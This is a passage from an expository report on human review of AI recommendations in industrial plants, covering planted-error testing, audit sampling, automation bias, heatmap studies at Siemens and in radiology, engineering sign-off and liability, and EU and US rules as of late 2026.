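Airports make rare targets less rare by using X-ray software that projects fictitious weapons into images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have found one, and those who fall below a monthly standard get more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that detection was better at airports that used the system than at those that did not, but the performance data are classified.

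Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and showed the answer after each, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays, with little sign of a benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. A factory that adds only test cases with excessive feed rates may therefore teach its reviewers to look for those without helping them notice a stuck thermometer.

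Chen and Howe had less success when they compared double reading, in which two people search every image, with single reading plus many planted targets, which took about the same amount of work. The planted targets raised both detections and false alarms, but they found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. They decided not to recommend a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms.

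More false alarms may be acceptable where a missed error could injure someone, but the plant should count them. Adding 12 planted errors a month to the 123 recommendations in the queue raises the harmful share from 2.4% to 11%. The software must withdraw each planted recommendation whatever the reviewer decides, and it should plant none during a process upset.

The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure the reviewers' miss rate, which is otherwise a guess. Evans and colleagues suggested their method for this purpose as well. After a year, the plant has 144 results. If reviewers missed 29 of them, their miss rate is about 20%, and the true figure probably lies between 14% and 27%. The 12 results from a single month would be too few for a useful estimate.

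### Audits of what got through

Planted errors test the reviewer but provide no information about the recommendations that skip review. With the 90% threshold, the software releases 850 of these a month, and 20 of them are harmful. If someone checks a random 5%, or about 42, they can expect to find one harmful recommendation. The chance that a month's sample contains none is more than one in three, so finding none in a single month is weak evidence that the released recommendations are safe. A year's sample of about 500 should contain around 12.

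The auditor is again looking for rare errors, about one in 42. Comparing predicted and measured peaks to test the simulation takes no vigilance, so software can do it for every released change and leave the auditor the questions that can't be answered with sensor data. The auditor's sample has to be random, because a sample of suspicious-looking changes won't show how often the others are wrong.

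### Rotation, batches and limits on the tool

Given the vigilance results, it makes sense to rotate people every half hour when they watch a live process. The case for rotation is weaker in a review queue, because the mammogram readers improved with time and each new reviewer knows less about what happened earlier in the shift.

Grouping similar recommendations saves the reviewer from switching between subjects and makes an odd one easier to spot. But if feed proposals arrive once an hour and the software waits for ten of them, the first is delayed by nine hours. Batching can also encourage reviewers to approve proposals in bulk, as with the discounts at Zalando. The software can show similar proposals one after another and still require a separate decision on each.

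Limiting how many recommendations the tool may submit deals with the overload directly. Suppose the tool produces 3.8 recommendations an hour and the engineer can review four an hour, but the software allows only four in the system at once, including the one under review. The average time a recommendation spends in the system falls from five hours to about 37 minutes, but the software turns away 18% of recommendations. Because some of those would have been good, the tool should have to rank its proposals and withdraw an old one when it has a better one.

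A limit on the number of proposals gives the tool's developers a reason to pack several changes into one proposal. Proposals may also get larger when their number isn't limited. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as developers used more AI. The reactor's limit should therefore count changed settings, so that a proposal to alter feed, coolant flow and temperature together counts as three.

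## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The reactor calculations assumed that reviewers miss 20% of harmful recommendations and reject 5% of sound ones. Researchers have measured both kinds of error for people who inspect circuit boards, read X-rays and check physics solutions. In some of these studies the reviewers caught nearly every AI error, and in others the results were worse than if the AI had worked alone.

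### Inspection without AI

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises a 2012 review by Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, of inspection research going back to the 1950s. Error rates of 20% to 30% are common, and inspectors pass bad parts more often than they reject good ones. Some inspectors miss even the most obvious defects. More recently, *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) gives the same range for most tasks, and a best rate of about one error in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject decisions.

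Error rates can be far higher on hard tasks. *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater* (Leach and Morris, 1998) reports error rates of 47% for visual inspection and 24% for magnetic particle inspection, in which iron particles gather at cracks in a magnetised weld.

Averages also hide large differences in accuracy between types of defect. In See's study, inspectors at several nuclear weapons sites were trained to 90% accuracy and then examined small foil tabs. In preliminary results, their accuracy still ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. A reactor reviewer who misses 20% of harmful recommendations on average may catch every unit error but miss nearly all heat balance errors.

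### Automation bias and needless overruling

Reviewers can make two opposite errors with an AI's advice. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately, and the other is needless overruling, which means rejecting advice that was right.

Automation bias can come from sensible experience. If a tool is right 97 times in 100, most checks only confirm its answer, and a busy reviewer starts to skip them. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reviews earlier research on software that marks suspicious places in an image. The marks that help most when they are right also tend to do the most harm when they are wrong. In one study of tumour images, people found more tumours inside a solid circle than inside a dashed one, but missed more tumours outside it. In mammography,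 such marks helped weaker readers but made strong readers worse.

When reviewers overrule an AI needlessly, it is often because they cannot check its advice. If the AI labels a circuit board faulty without showing where the fault is, the inspector has to search the whole board. Many inspectors who find nothing trust their own eyes over the unexplained verdict. Müller and colleagues cite work in which people often contradicted correct but unexplained verdicts and did much worse as a result.

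A short formula shows when a review does more good than harm. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the reviewer overrules, and e the share of right answers that the reviewer overrules. For yes-or-no decisions, the error rate is

without review: p

with review: p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e

Review leaves fewer errors when

p > e / (d + e)

For the reactor, p is 0.05, d is 0.8 and e is 0.05, so the break-even point is 5.9%. If the reviewers saw all 1,000 recommendations in a month, they would stop 40 harmful ones and block about 48 sound ones. Total errors would rise slightly, but the review would still be worthwhile because a harmful change costs the plant far more than a lost improvement. As the tool improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and needless rejections matter more.

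### The Siemens experiment

The best factory evidence comes from an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). It took place in the summer of 2021 with the workforce of one shift, who knew the products and had an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

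Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. They randomly assigned some workers to also see a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where the board seems to differ from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heatmaps could explain a systematic difference between the groups.

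Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 made 9,600 assessments. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defects missed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 2 | 3 |
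| Workers with score | 88.6% | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns show average counts per worker, calculated from the published percentages and rounded. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI on both kinds of error. On these images, the factory would have done better to follow the AI without review, however it weighs missed defects against scrapped boards.

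This result came from workers overruling correct predictions, not from automation bias. Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions, which is a good rate, but the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 images. They also overruled 6.5% of its 195 correct predictions, or about 13 images each. By the formula, a review with these rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 7% of the time, and this one was wrong 2.5% of the time.

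The heatmap improved both rates. Workers who had it overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions and only 1.4% of correct ones, and about three quarters of them outperformed the AI. Both groups took about five seconds per image. The heatmap may have helped because workers could compare the marked spot with the picture of the faultless board and quickly judge whether it was a defect.

But the gain was in fewer needless rejections. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 92.9% for the AI alone. They caught most of the defects the AI had missed but approved about as many defective parts that it had flagged. Adding such a review would therefore have done almost nothing to keep additional dangerous parts from leaving the factory.

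The experiment has several limits. No group worked without AI, so it does not show whether the bare score helped or hurt the workers. The rates for wrong predictions come from five images, so they reflect about 15 accepted wrong predictions in one group and four in the other. Defects are rarer than 14% on a real production line, and people miss a larger share of things they rarely see. Workers might also have overruled the AI less if they had known how accurate it was.

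Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 82.2% for the AI alone, 79.1% for radiologists who saw only its score, and 83.8% for those who also saw a heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI, but they raised many more false alarms. On average, a radiologist with only the score missed about 1.3 fewer of the seven lesions than the AI and wrongly flagged about 11 more healthy X-rays. That review is worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for a possible cancer.

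The heatmap made the radiologists follow the AI more often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions with the heatmap and 57.7% without it.

### When the explanation is wrong

A heatmap is calculated separately from the AI's verdict and can mark the wrong place even when the verdict is correct. Müller and colleagues tested what happens in such cases in two laboratory experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. They showed participants pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars, of which at most one was faulty. Participants first received a message stating whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty, then had five seconds to decide for themselves.

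The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors. In one part of each experiment, participants saw only the message. In another, a red box also marked the supposed fault. For some faulty moulds, the message was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the real fault. The second experiment used only the fault that had been hardest to see.

| Faulty moulds that the AI had classified correctly | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box |
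|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Experiment 1, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Experiment 2, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Experiment 2, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of cases, compared with 75% without a box. Many seem to have rejected the AI's correct verdict that the mould was faulty because they saw nothing wrong with the bar it had marked.

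The same could happen at the reactor. Suppose the reactor is losing cooling because of scale in the jacket, and the tool correctly recommends cutting the feed but attributes the problem to a failing coolant pump. The operator checks the pump, finds it running normally, and rejects the recommendation.

Across all the moulds in the second experiment, the boxes still cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes were in the right place. On these figures, boxes would reduce errors on correctly flagged moulds as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably stop relying on boxes that were wrong so often. The calculation also treats every fault as equally bad, and a company may care more about the few serious faults that people miss because of a misplaced box.

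The participants were mostly young adults with no factory experience, and two thirds of the moulds were faulty. The size of the effect could be quite different among trained inspectors. The shift in attention is harder to dismiss because Müller and colleagues cite similar findings from X-ray reading, luggage screening and surgery.

### Why studies of explanations disagree

The Siemens result is at the favourable end of a mixed literature. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image areas that influenced an AI's classification. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or worsened it. The method used to produce the maps mattered surprisingly little.

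The participants' task mattered more. In some experiments they judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, and the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In others they classified the image themselves with the AI's help, and the maps helped less often, usually only when the AI was right. Reviewers in a plant need to catch the AI's errors, so the second group of results is discouraging. The radiologists fit this pattern, but the Siemens workers were an exception.

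The difference may depend partly on whether the reviewer can use the map to verify the answer. Müller cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld, who suggest that explanations help only as far as they make verification possible. A saliency map normally shows where the AI looked but not what it concluded from that area. At Siemens, the heatmap marked a deviation from a standard board, and the standard board was on the same screen. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion. The AI was also wrong on 10% of the X-rays, compared with 2.5% of the circuit boards, so following it more often was riskier.

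*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on classification tasks, covering many kinds of explanation. It uses the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Participants | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
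| AI with explanation against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI without it | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.52 lifts an average person to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group, and a difference of 0.09 to about the 54th. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, and the explanation adds very little. Even that small gain from explanations is doubtful, because it was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

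An average effect near zero doesn't rule out large effects in particular tasks. Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results, so an explanation could work as well in a given plant as the one at Siemens did. The plant would have to test this with its own reviewers. Asking them whether the explanation helps is not enough, because, as Müller notes, saliency maps often increase people's trust in an AI without improving their decisions.

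Haag's comparisons do not show whether the person adds anything to the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, as reviewing does. Combinations tended to do better than either partner when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

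This fits the studies of pricing and stocking decisions, where managers helped most when they knew something that was missing from the data. It is also a reason to prefer reviewers for the reactor's queue who have information about the plant that the tool lacks.

### From images to engineering reasoning

An inspector can often settle a doubt by looking again, but a reviewer of an engineering recommendation may have to redo part of a calculation or notice that the tool has left something out. There are few studies of how people check such recommendations, and those studies are small.

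Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students at one university to judge four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. Each gave an answer to a multiple-choice question and a brief reason. One solution in each subject was wrong, and the researchers had chosen questions that the model got wrong in most of 100 attempts.

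The students rejected 16 of the 76 correct solutions they saw (21.1%) but accepted only six of the 76 wrong ones (7.9%). The survey had just asked how well they could detect AI hallucinations, which may have made them more suspicious. Deutsch and Oca also cite a study of ChatGPT's programming answers, in which participants overlooked the errors in nearly 40% of cases and often liked the clear, professional tone of wrong answers.

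Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge the solutions less accurately (correlation −0.36), but this could be because weaker students use AI more. Each student judged only four solutions, so one different judgement changes a student's score by 25 percentage points.

The formula makes these results comparable with those of Senoner and colleagues. The last column gives the AI error rate above which each group's review would reduce total errors.

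| Reviewers | AI answers that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overruled | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 2.5% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 7% |
| Siemens workers, with heatmap | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists, score only | 10% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 32% |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 10% | 49.2% | 17.9% | 26% |
| Engineering students | 50% | 7.9% | 21.1% | 19% |

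GPT-5.1 gave wrong answers in about 24% of its attempts at the mechanics questions. If the students checked answers with that error rate, about 18% of their verdicts would be wrong, a modest improvement on the model's 24%. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time, about 20% of their verdicts would be wrong, four times the model's error rate. These estimates assume that the students would judge answers the same way whatever the model's error rate, though they might become less suspicious of a better model.

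The students had a complete question in front of them. In practice, the tool may not have all the relevant facts, and its errors can be omissions. Gass, in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, describes the electrical design for a heat pump system in one house. The AI suggested wire and circuit breakers that matched common practice. The designer compared the suggestions with the US electrical code and the labels on the equipment and found several gaps:

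- The label called for a circuit that could carry at least 22 amperes, but the AI suggested a wire size that, according to Gass, is generally limited to 20 amperes in this application.
- The AI sometimes proposed single-pole breakers for equipment that needs two-pole ones.
- It did not mention that outdoor wiring has to withstand wet conditions.

Gass attributes these errors to incomplete assumptions rather than faulty arithmetic, so repeating the AI's calculation would not have revealed them. The case shows that a careful designer can find such gaps, but it gives no error rates, and a single installation cannot show how often other designers would miss them or whether this designer missed any.

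Only the trial in *DUCTILE* involved practising engineers using a language model for an industrial task. Two engineers at an aerospace company supervised an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that prepared load data for a structural analysis. The researchers built four traps into the task: an unfamiliar file format, imperial units, renamed points on the structure, and a correction factor of 1.04. One engineer approved the agent's plan and checked the files at the end. The other, who had not worked with agents before, requested one step at a time and inspected each result.

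Both reached the same correct result. The agent also passed all ten repeat runs, so the trial doesn't show whether the engineers would have noticed a mistake. Ten successes are also weak evidence of the agent's reliability, since an agent that fails a quarter of the time would pass ten runs in a row about 6% of the time. *DUCTILE* calls for a larger controlled comparison of engineers working with and without an agent.

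How many errors practising engineers catch in recommendations from current language models is therefore unknown. The Siemens workers and the radiologists were professionals, but they judged images with an older kind of AI. The students judged a language model's answers to textbook questions, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. None of the figures from these studies can be assumed to apply to the reactor's reviewers. The plant can estimate its own miss rate with planted errors, as described for the review queue. It should also include recommendations known to be sound, to measure how often reviewers reject good proposals.

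### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. For the feed proposal, an engineer would check the coolant temperature and the condition of the jacket, then write down the highest feed they would accept. The software would then show the tool's figure of 4.6 cubic metres an hour. If the engineer had written 4.4, both figures would need to be justified before the engineer could approve the proposal.

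Using both a human inspector and an AI could catch many more defects if they make different mistakes. Suppose the inspector alone misses 25% of defects and the AI misses 7%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss less than 2% of defects. But they would disagree about roughly 28% of the defective parts, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. If the inspector's judgment is always accepted, the miss rate returns to 25%. The real gain would also be smaller because both are likely to miss defects that are hard to see.

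None of the experiments above tested this order. The Siemens workers saw the score with the image, the chocolate participants read the AI's verdict beforehand, and the students saw each question together with its solution. Reviewers may also defend an answer once they have written it down, which would lead them to overrule the AI needlessly more often. The method takes more time because the reviewer does the whole task, so it suits a few serious recommendations better than a long queue. A measurement or a second engineer, rather than the first reviewer, should settle disagreements.

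### Checking against source data

A reviewer can also compare a recommendation with information that the tool did not produce. This remedy has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. Reviewers at Siemens had a picture of a faultless board as well as the heatmap, and Gass's designer used the code and the equipment labels to find the gaps. At the reactor, the review screen could show a heat balance from measured coolant flow and temperatures next to the tool's claim of spare cooling capacity.

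The chocolate experiments suggest a weakness in this approach, which is that reviewers may check only the data the tool shows them. A tool that does not account for wet conditions will not link to the rule on outdoor wiring. The plant should therefore write a short list of checks for each kind of recommendation, independent of what the tool shows. For a feed increase, the list might include the date of the last jacket inspection, the solvent content and the supplier of the raw material.

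The second engineer in *DUCTILE* applied a similar idea by inspecting each of the agent's intermediate results. An error in units is easier to see in one converted load than in a finished summary. But inspecting every result takes work, and *DUCTILE* warns that supervising agents can become exhausting.

### Showing which assumptions matter

A reviewer with fifteen minutes cannot check every input, so it helps to know which ones could change the decision. Software can vary each assumption within a plausible range and repeat the simulation. Suppose the predicted peak temperature for the feed increase is 86 °C and the limit is 90 °C. The peak might be 88 °C if the coolant is 2 °C warmer than measured, and 91 °C if scale has reduced the jacket's heat transfer by 10%. The engineer should spend the fifteen minutes checking the jacket, because a plausible error there would put the peak above the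 limit.

There is no direct evidence for this remedy. The most similar method in Haag's analysis is the counterfactual explanation, which shows what change in the inputs would have led the AI to a different answer. It made no measurable difference to people's accuracy (−0.02, confidence interval −0.26 to 0.21). But counterfactual explanations concern the AI's answer, whereas the reactor analysis concerns the temperature in the tank, which an engineer can compare with measurements.

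Like the fixed rules, the analysis misses any hazard that nobody has included, such as an impurity in the raw material. A reviewer who sees a tidy list of assumptions may also be less likely to look for missing ones.

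## Expert sign-off and legal responsibility

In the reactor's scheme, only tier 4 recommendations, which could injure someone or weaken a safeguard, need a sign-off. Before that, they go through fixed rule checks and an engineer's review. The sign-off adds a named person who can still reject the recommendation and is responsible for the result.

### What a signature adds to a review

Suppose an AI tool recommends thinning the wall of a bracket that holds a brake line. The proposal may go to whichever reviewer is free, who reads it, checks whatever looks doubtful, and approves or rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, the record may show only that "engineering" did.

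The sign-off record must name the person who approved the design, so that a customer or a court knows whom to ask. That person must be competent in the type of part being approved. A good process engineer, for example, may not be competent to approve brake parts. The reviewer needs the loads, the material data, the calculation and any inputs the AI tool changed, because nobody can judge a wall thickness from a summary. They also need the power to refuse without a manager getting a more willing colleague to sign instead. They may be legally liable, so they could lose their licence or be sued if they approve a design carelessly.

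The signature confirms that certain people did certain work, and the amount of work varies. It doesn't guarantee that the bracket will hold. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a British professional body, announced a guide to software calculations in The Structural Engineer's *Calculation models* (2026). The guide is accompanied by a form, the *Calculation model design & check certificate*. The form's wording, as printed in *Calculation models*, states that the designer has checked their own calculations and a technical manager has reviewed them. The checking statement confirms that the data are accurate and complete, the methods are suitable and correctly applied, and the results are consistent with the inputs and with expectations.

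The form also distinguishes four depths of checking:

- **Process:** the checker confirms that the designer has done all the required analysis and calculations.
- **Spot checks:** the checker examines key elements whose failure could threaten lives or the structure.
- **Basic:** the checker looks for failures that could cause a collapse or significant damage.
- **Full:** the checker goes through every element in detail.

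An undersized bolt in a minor joint could get past the first three even if the checker did everything the form describes. Anyone who relies on the signature therefore needs to know how thorough the check was as well as who signed.

### Signing off an AI-assisted calculation

Suppose the plant wants to place a spare heat exchanger above the reactor, on a steel beam 8 metres long with a support at each end. The exchanger weighs 60 kilonewtons, about six tonnes, and sits at the middle of the beam. The designer uses a language model to help with the calculation.

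IStructE's guidance on language models, a companion to IStructE's *Calculation models*, advises engineers to treat the model as an inexperienced junior colleague. The designer should name the country and type of structure, ask about one aspect of the design at a time, and request formulas with clause numbers and definitions. A human should then do the calculation. The designer therefore asks only for the formula for the largest bending moment, the quantity that determines how strong the beam must be. The model answers

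M = PL / 8 = 60 × 8 / 8 = 60 kilonewton-metres

where P is the total load and L the length of the beam.

IStructE warns that models often invent equations, so the designer checks for this one in a handbook and finds it. But the equation is for a load spread evenly along the beam. For a load at the middle, the formula is PL / 4, which gives 120. The designer overlooks the difference, repeats the arithmetic, gets 60 again, and chooses a beam 260 mm deep. The technical manager also misses the mistake.

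The calculation then goes to the checker. IStructE requires the checker to be a competent chartered or licensed engineer who knows how such a calculation should be done and accepts responsibility for its correctness. The checker first applies a rule of thumb from *Quick Methods* (Hanson, 2006) that a steel beam's depth should be roughly one twenty-fourth of its span. That gives 333 mm, so 260 mm looks shallow. The checker works out the moment from the drawing, gets 120 and refuses to sign. The designer chooses a beam about 350 mm deep, and the checker checks the new calculation before signing the certificate.

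The checker could have asked a language model for a second opinion, but the same model might have given the same wrong formula. IStructE says language models cannot currently be relied on as independent checkers. For the two highest categories of check in the UK's standard for major roads and bridges, it wants the designer to record which model they used and the checker to avoid any tool built on that model. It can be hard to tell which model a tool is built on, because many companies' own tools are commercial models under another name. Using a different model does not guarantee independence either, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors. The hand calculation is a stronger check because it starts from the drawing.

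Designers may still use a model to look for gaps in their own work. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design* describes how the American firm IMEG has a chatbot compare equipment schedules and flag mismatches, such as an electrical load that differs between two documents. The engineer of record, who is legally responsible for the design, does the final review. This is the firm's own account, and it gives no error rates.

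Part of IStructE's case for caution is dated. To show that language models calculate unreliably, it quotes ChatGPT's June 2025 description of its own weaknesses, which is little evidence about newer models. But the beam would have been too weak even with perfect arithmetic, because the formula was wrong for the load.

### How well design checks find human errors

The classic research on this question dates from the 1980s. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, attribute a large proportion of structural failures to human error during design, and think adequate checking could have averted many of them. They surveyed three kinds of checking:

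- self-checking by the designer
- detailed checking by an independent engineer
- overview checking, which asks whether the result as a whole is reasonable

For each kind, they built a mathematical model of how the size of an error, the time available and the checker's experience affect the result. They describe their survey data as limited and their findings as preliminary.

Because nobody can experiment with real buildings, Stewart and Melchers also simulated the design of a rafter, the sloping roof beam in the steel frame of a factory hall. Checking efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most. If efficiency means the share of errors a check finds, such a check misses 10% to 40% of them. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. These results come from a simulation and don't show that real checkers find 60% to 90% of errors.

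Their decision model in *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* is used to determine when an independent check is worth paying for. It compares the cost of checking with the consequences of failure, for designers with and without insurance. For the same type of rafter, the best strategy was thorough self-checking plus an overview check. One independent check was also worthwhile if failure would be catastrophic.

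The value of an independent check depends heavily on the consequences of failure. In a simplified example, a check that costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of failure by one in 10,000 pays for itself only if a failure would cost more than $20 million. The check might be worthwhile for a beam above a reactor, but never for an office shelf bracket.

The result supports the reactor's practice of reserving sign-off for the top tier, but it assumes that designers check their own work thoroughly. A designer who accepted a formula from a language model may have no expectation of their own to compare the answer with. Self-checking could then be less useful than it was in the 1980s, and an independent check could be worthwhile even where a failure would be less serious.

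Hanson's later study reports how engineers found errors. He interviewed 35 structural engineers at nine firms that design buildings and collected 67 specific cases and 20 examples of common problems. In 23 of these 87, engineers found the error by comparing two approaches, such as a hand calculation and a computer result. In 22, they found it through experience with earlier projects, and in 14, the error was found only during or after construction.

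These figures count only errors that were found, so they aren't detection rates. In 39 of the 67 specific cases, an engineer had found another engineer's mistake, and in the other 28, their own. Hanson takes this as support for review by a second engineer, but he notes that experienced engineers spend more time reviewing other people's work and may prefer not to mention their own mistakes. His findings are more useful as a guide to checking methods. Comparisons, rules of thumb and tracing how a load reaches the foundations accounted for 35 of the 87. He considers all three teachable, and a plant can write them into its sign-off procedure.

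### When an engineer may seal AI work

Licensed engineers in the United States put a seal on plans and reports they take responsibility for. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered how this applies to AI. The case concerns an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review the work but had retired. The engineer had one AI program draft a report on groundwater contamination and another, new to the market, draft plans for changes to groundwater equipment.

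The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without keeping "responsible charge" of them, though it did not object to the use of AI for drafting. It considered the report partly acceptable. The engineer had checked it thoroughly but had put the client's private data into a public tool and left out technical citations. The board found no general duty to tell clients about AI use unless a contract requires it, but it recommended telling them when AI plays a large part.

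NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion. An engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet the definition. State licensing rules can be similar. North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) summarises that state's rule as requiring direct control of the work, full professional knowledge of it, and the authority to change or reject it throughout its development.

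This is a problem for any pipeline that delivers finished recommendations to an engineer for approval. If the engineer first sees the brake bracket when asked to approve it, they aren't in responsible charge of it under NSPE's definition, however carefully they read the proposal. The board compares using AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, then question the result until they understand it. Fixed rules can therefore be part of the engineer's involvement, as long as the engineer who signs helped write them or at least knows and accepts them.

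The board doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. Its opinions also concern licensed engineers, and a plant's process engineers may not hold a licence. The plant can still apply the same test to its own sign-offs.

### Blame without scrutiny

A signature can give a company someone to blame without making the design any safer. An engineer had approved the groundwater plans, but the client found the mistakes. Suppose the reactor's process engineer receives six sign-off requests a day, and each takes two hours to review properly. Only four fit into an eight-hour day, so the engineer must either delay the other two or sign them after a glance. Signing them keeps production moving, and if something goes wrong, the record shows that a qualified engineer approved the work.

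The best reply to this objection is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. A case from drug manufacturing gives this some support. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The letter required an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much review is enough. The article predicts that staff who could be held responsible will have little reason to cut their reviews, even when a tool has proved reliable.

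But liability cannot make up for information that the signer lacks. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of production faults at a drug company. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A later comparison by site showed that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when it did not find them. Some of those faults should have been rated high.

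The case is one consultant's anecdote, but greater personal liability would not have helped someone who saw one rating at a time notice the pattern. The company needed someone responsible for comparing the results as a group. It now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

A plant can also check how often its signers refuse. Suppose 2.4% of the recommendations that reach sign-off are harmful, the share in the reactor's review queue after better rules. The chance that 200 in a row contain no harmful one is 0.976²⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so an engineer who has signed 200 without refusing any has almost certainly approved a harmful one. If refusals are rare because managers overrule them or reassign the work, the plant has to fix that before it can rely much on the signatures.

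### What the law requires in late 2026

Rules in Europe and the United States differ in whether they demand a fixed technical limit, a competent human or both.

| Rules | Status | Fixed technical limit | Competent human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No set limit, but a person must be able to stop or override the system | Yes |
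| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; further AI requirements to follow | Yes | No general sign-off, but it must be possible to correct the machine |
| EU Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing | Draft | Yes: test criteria, and no language models in critical uses | Yes |
| FDA rules on medicine manufacturing | In force | None specific to AI in the warning letter | Yes, in the quality unit |
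| US employers' safety duties | In force; no rule specific to AI | Yes, such as machine guards | Yes |

### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore requires several of the things that distinguish a sign-off from a mere review, but it doesn't require a signature on each recommendation.

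None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm VdA, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products or used as their safety components. The reactor tool may never fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in areas such as water and electricity supply but not ordinary chemical production. A tool that only proposes settings is probably exempt unless it also serves as a safety component of regulated equipment.

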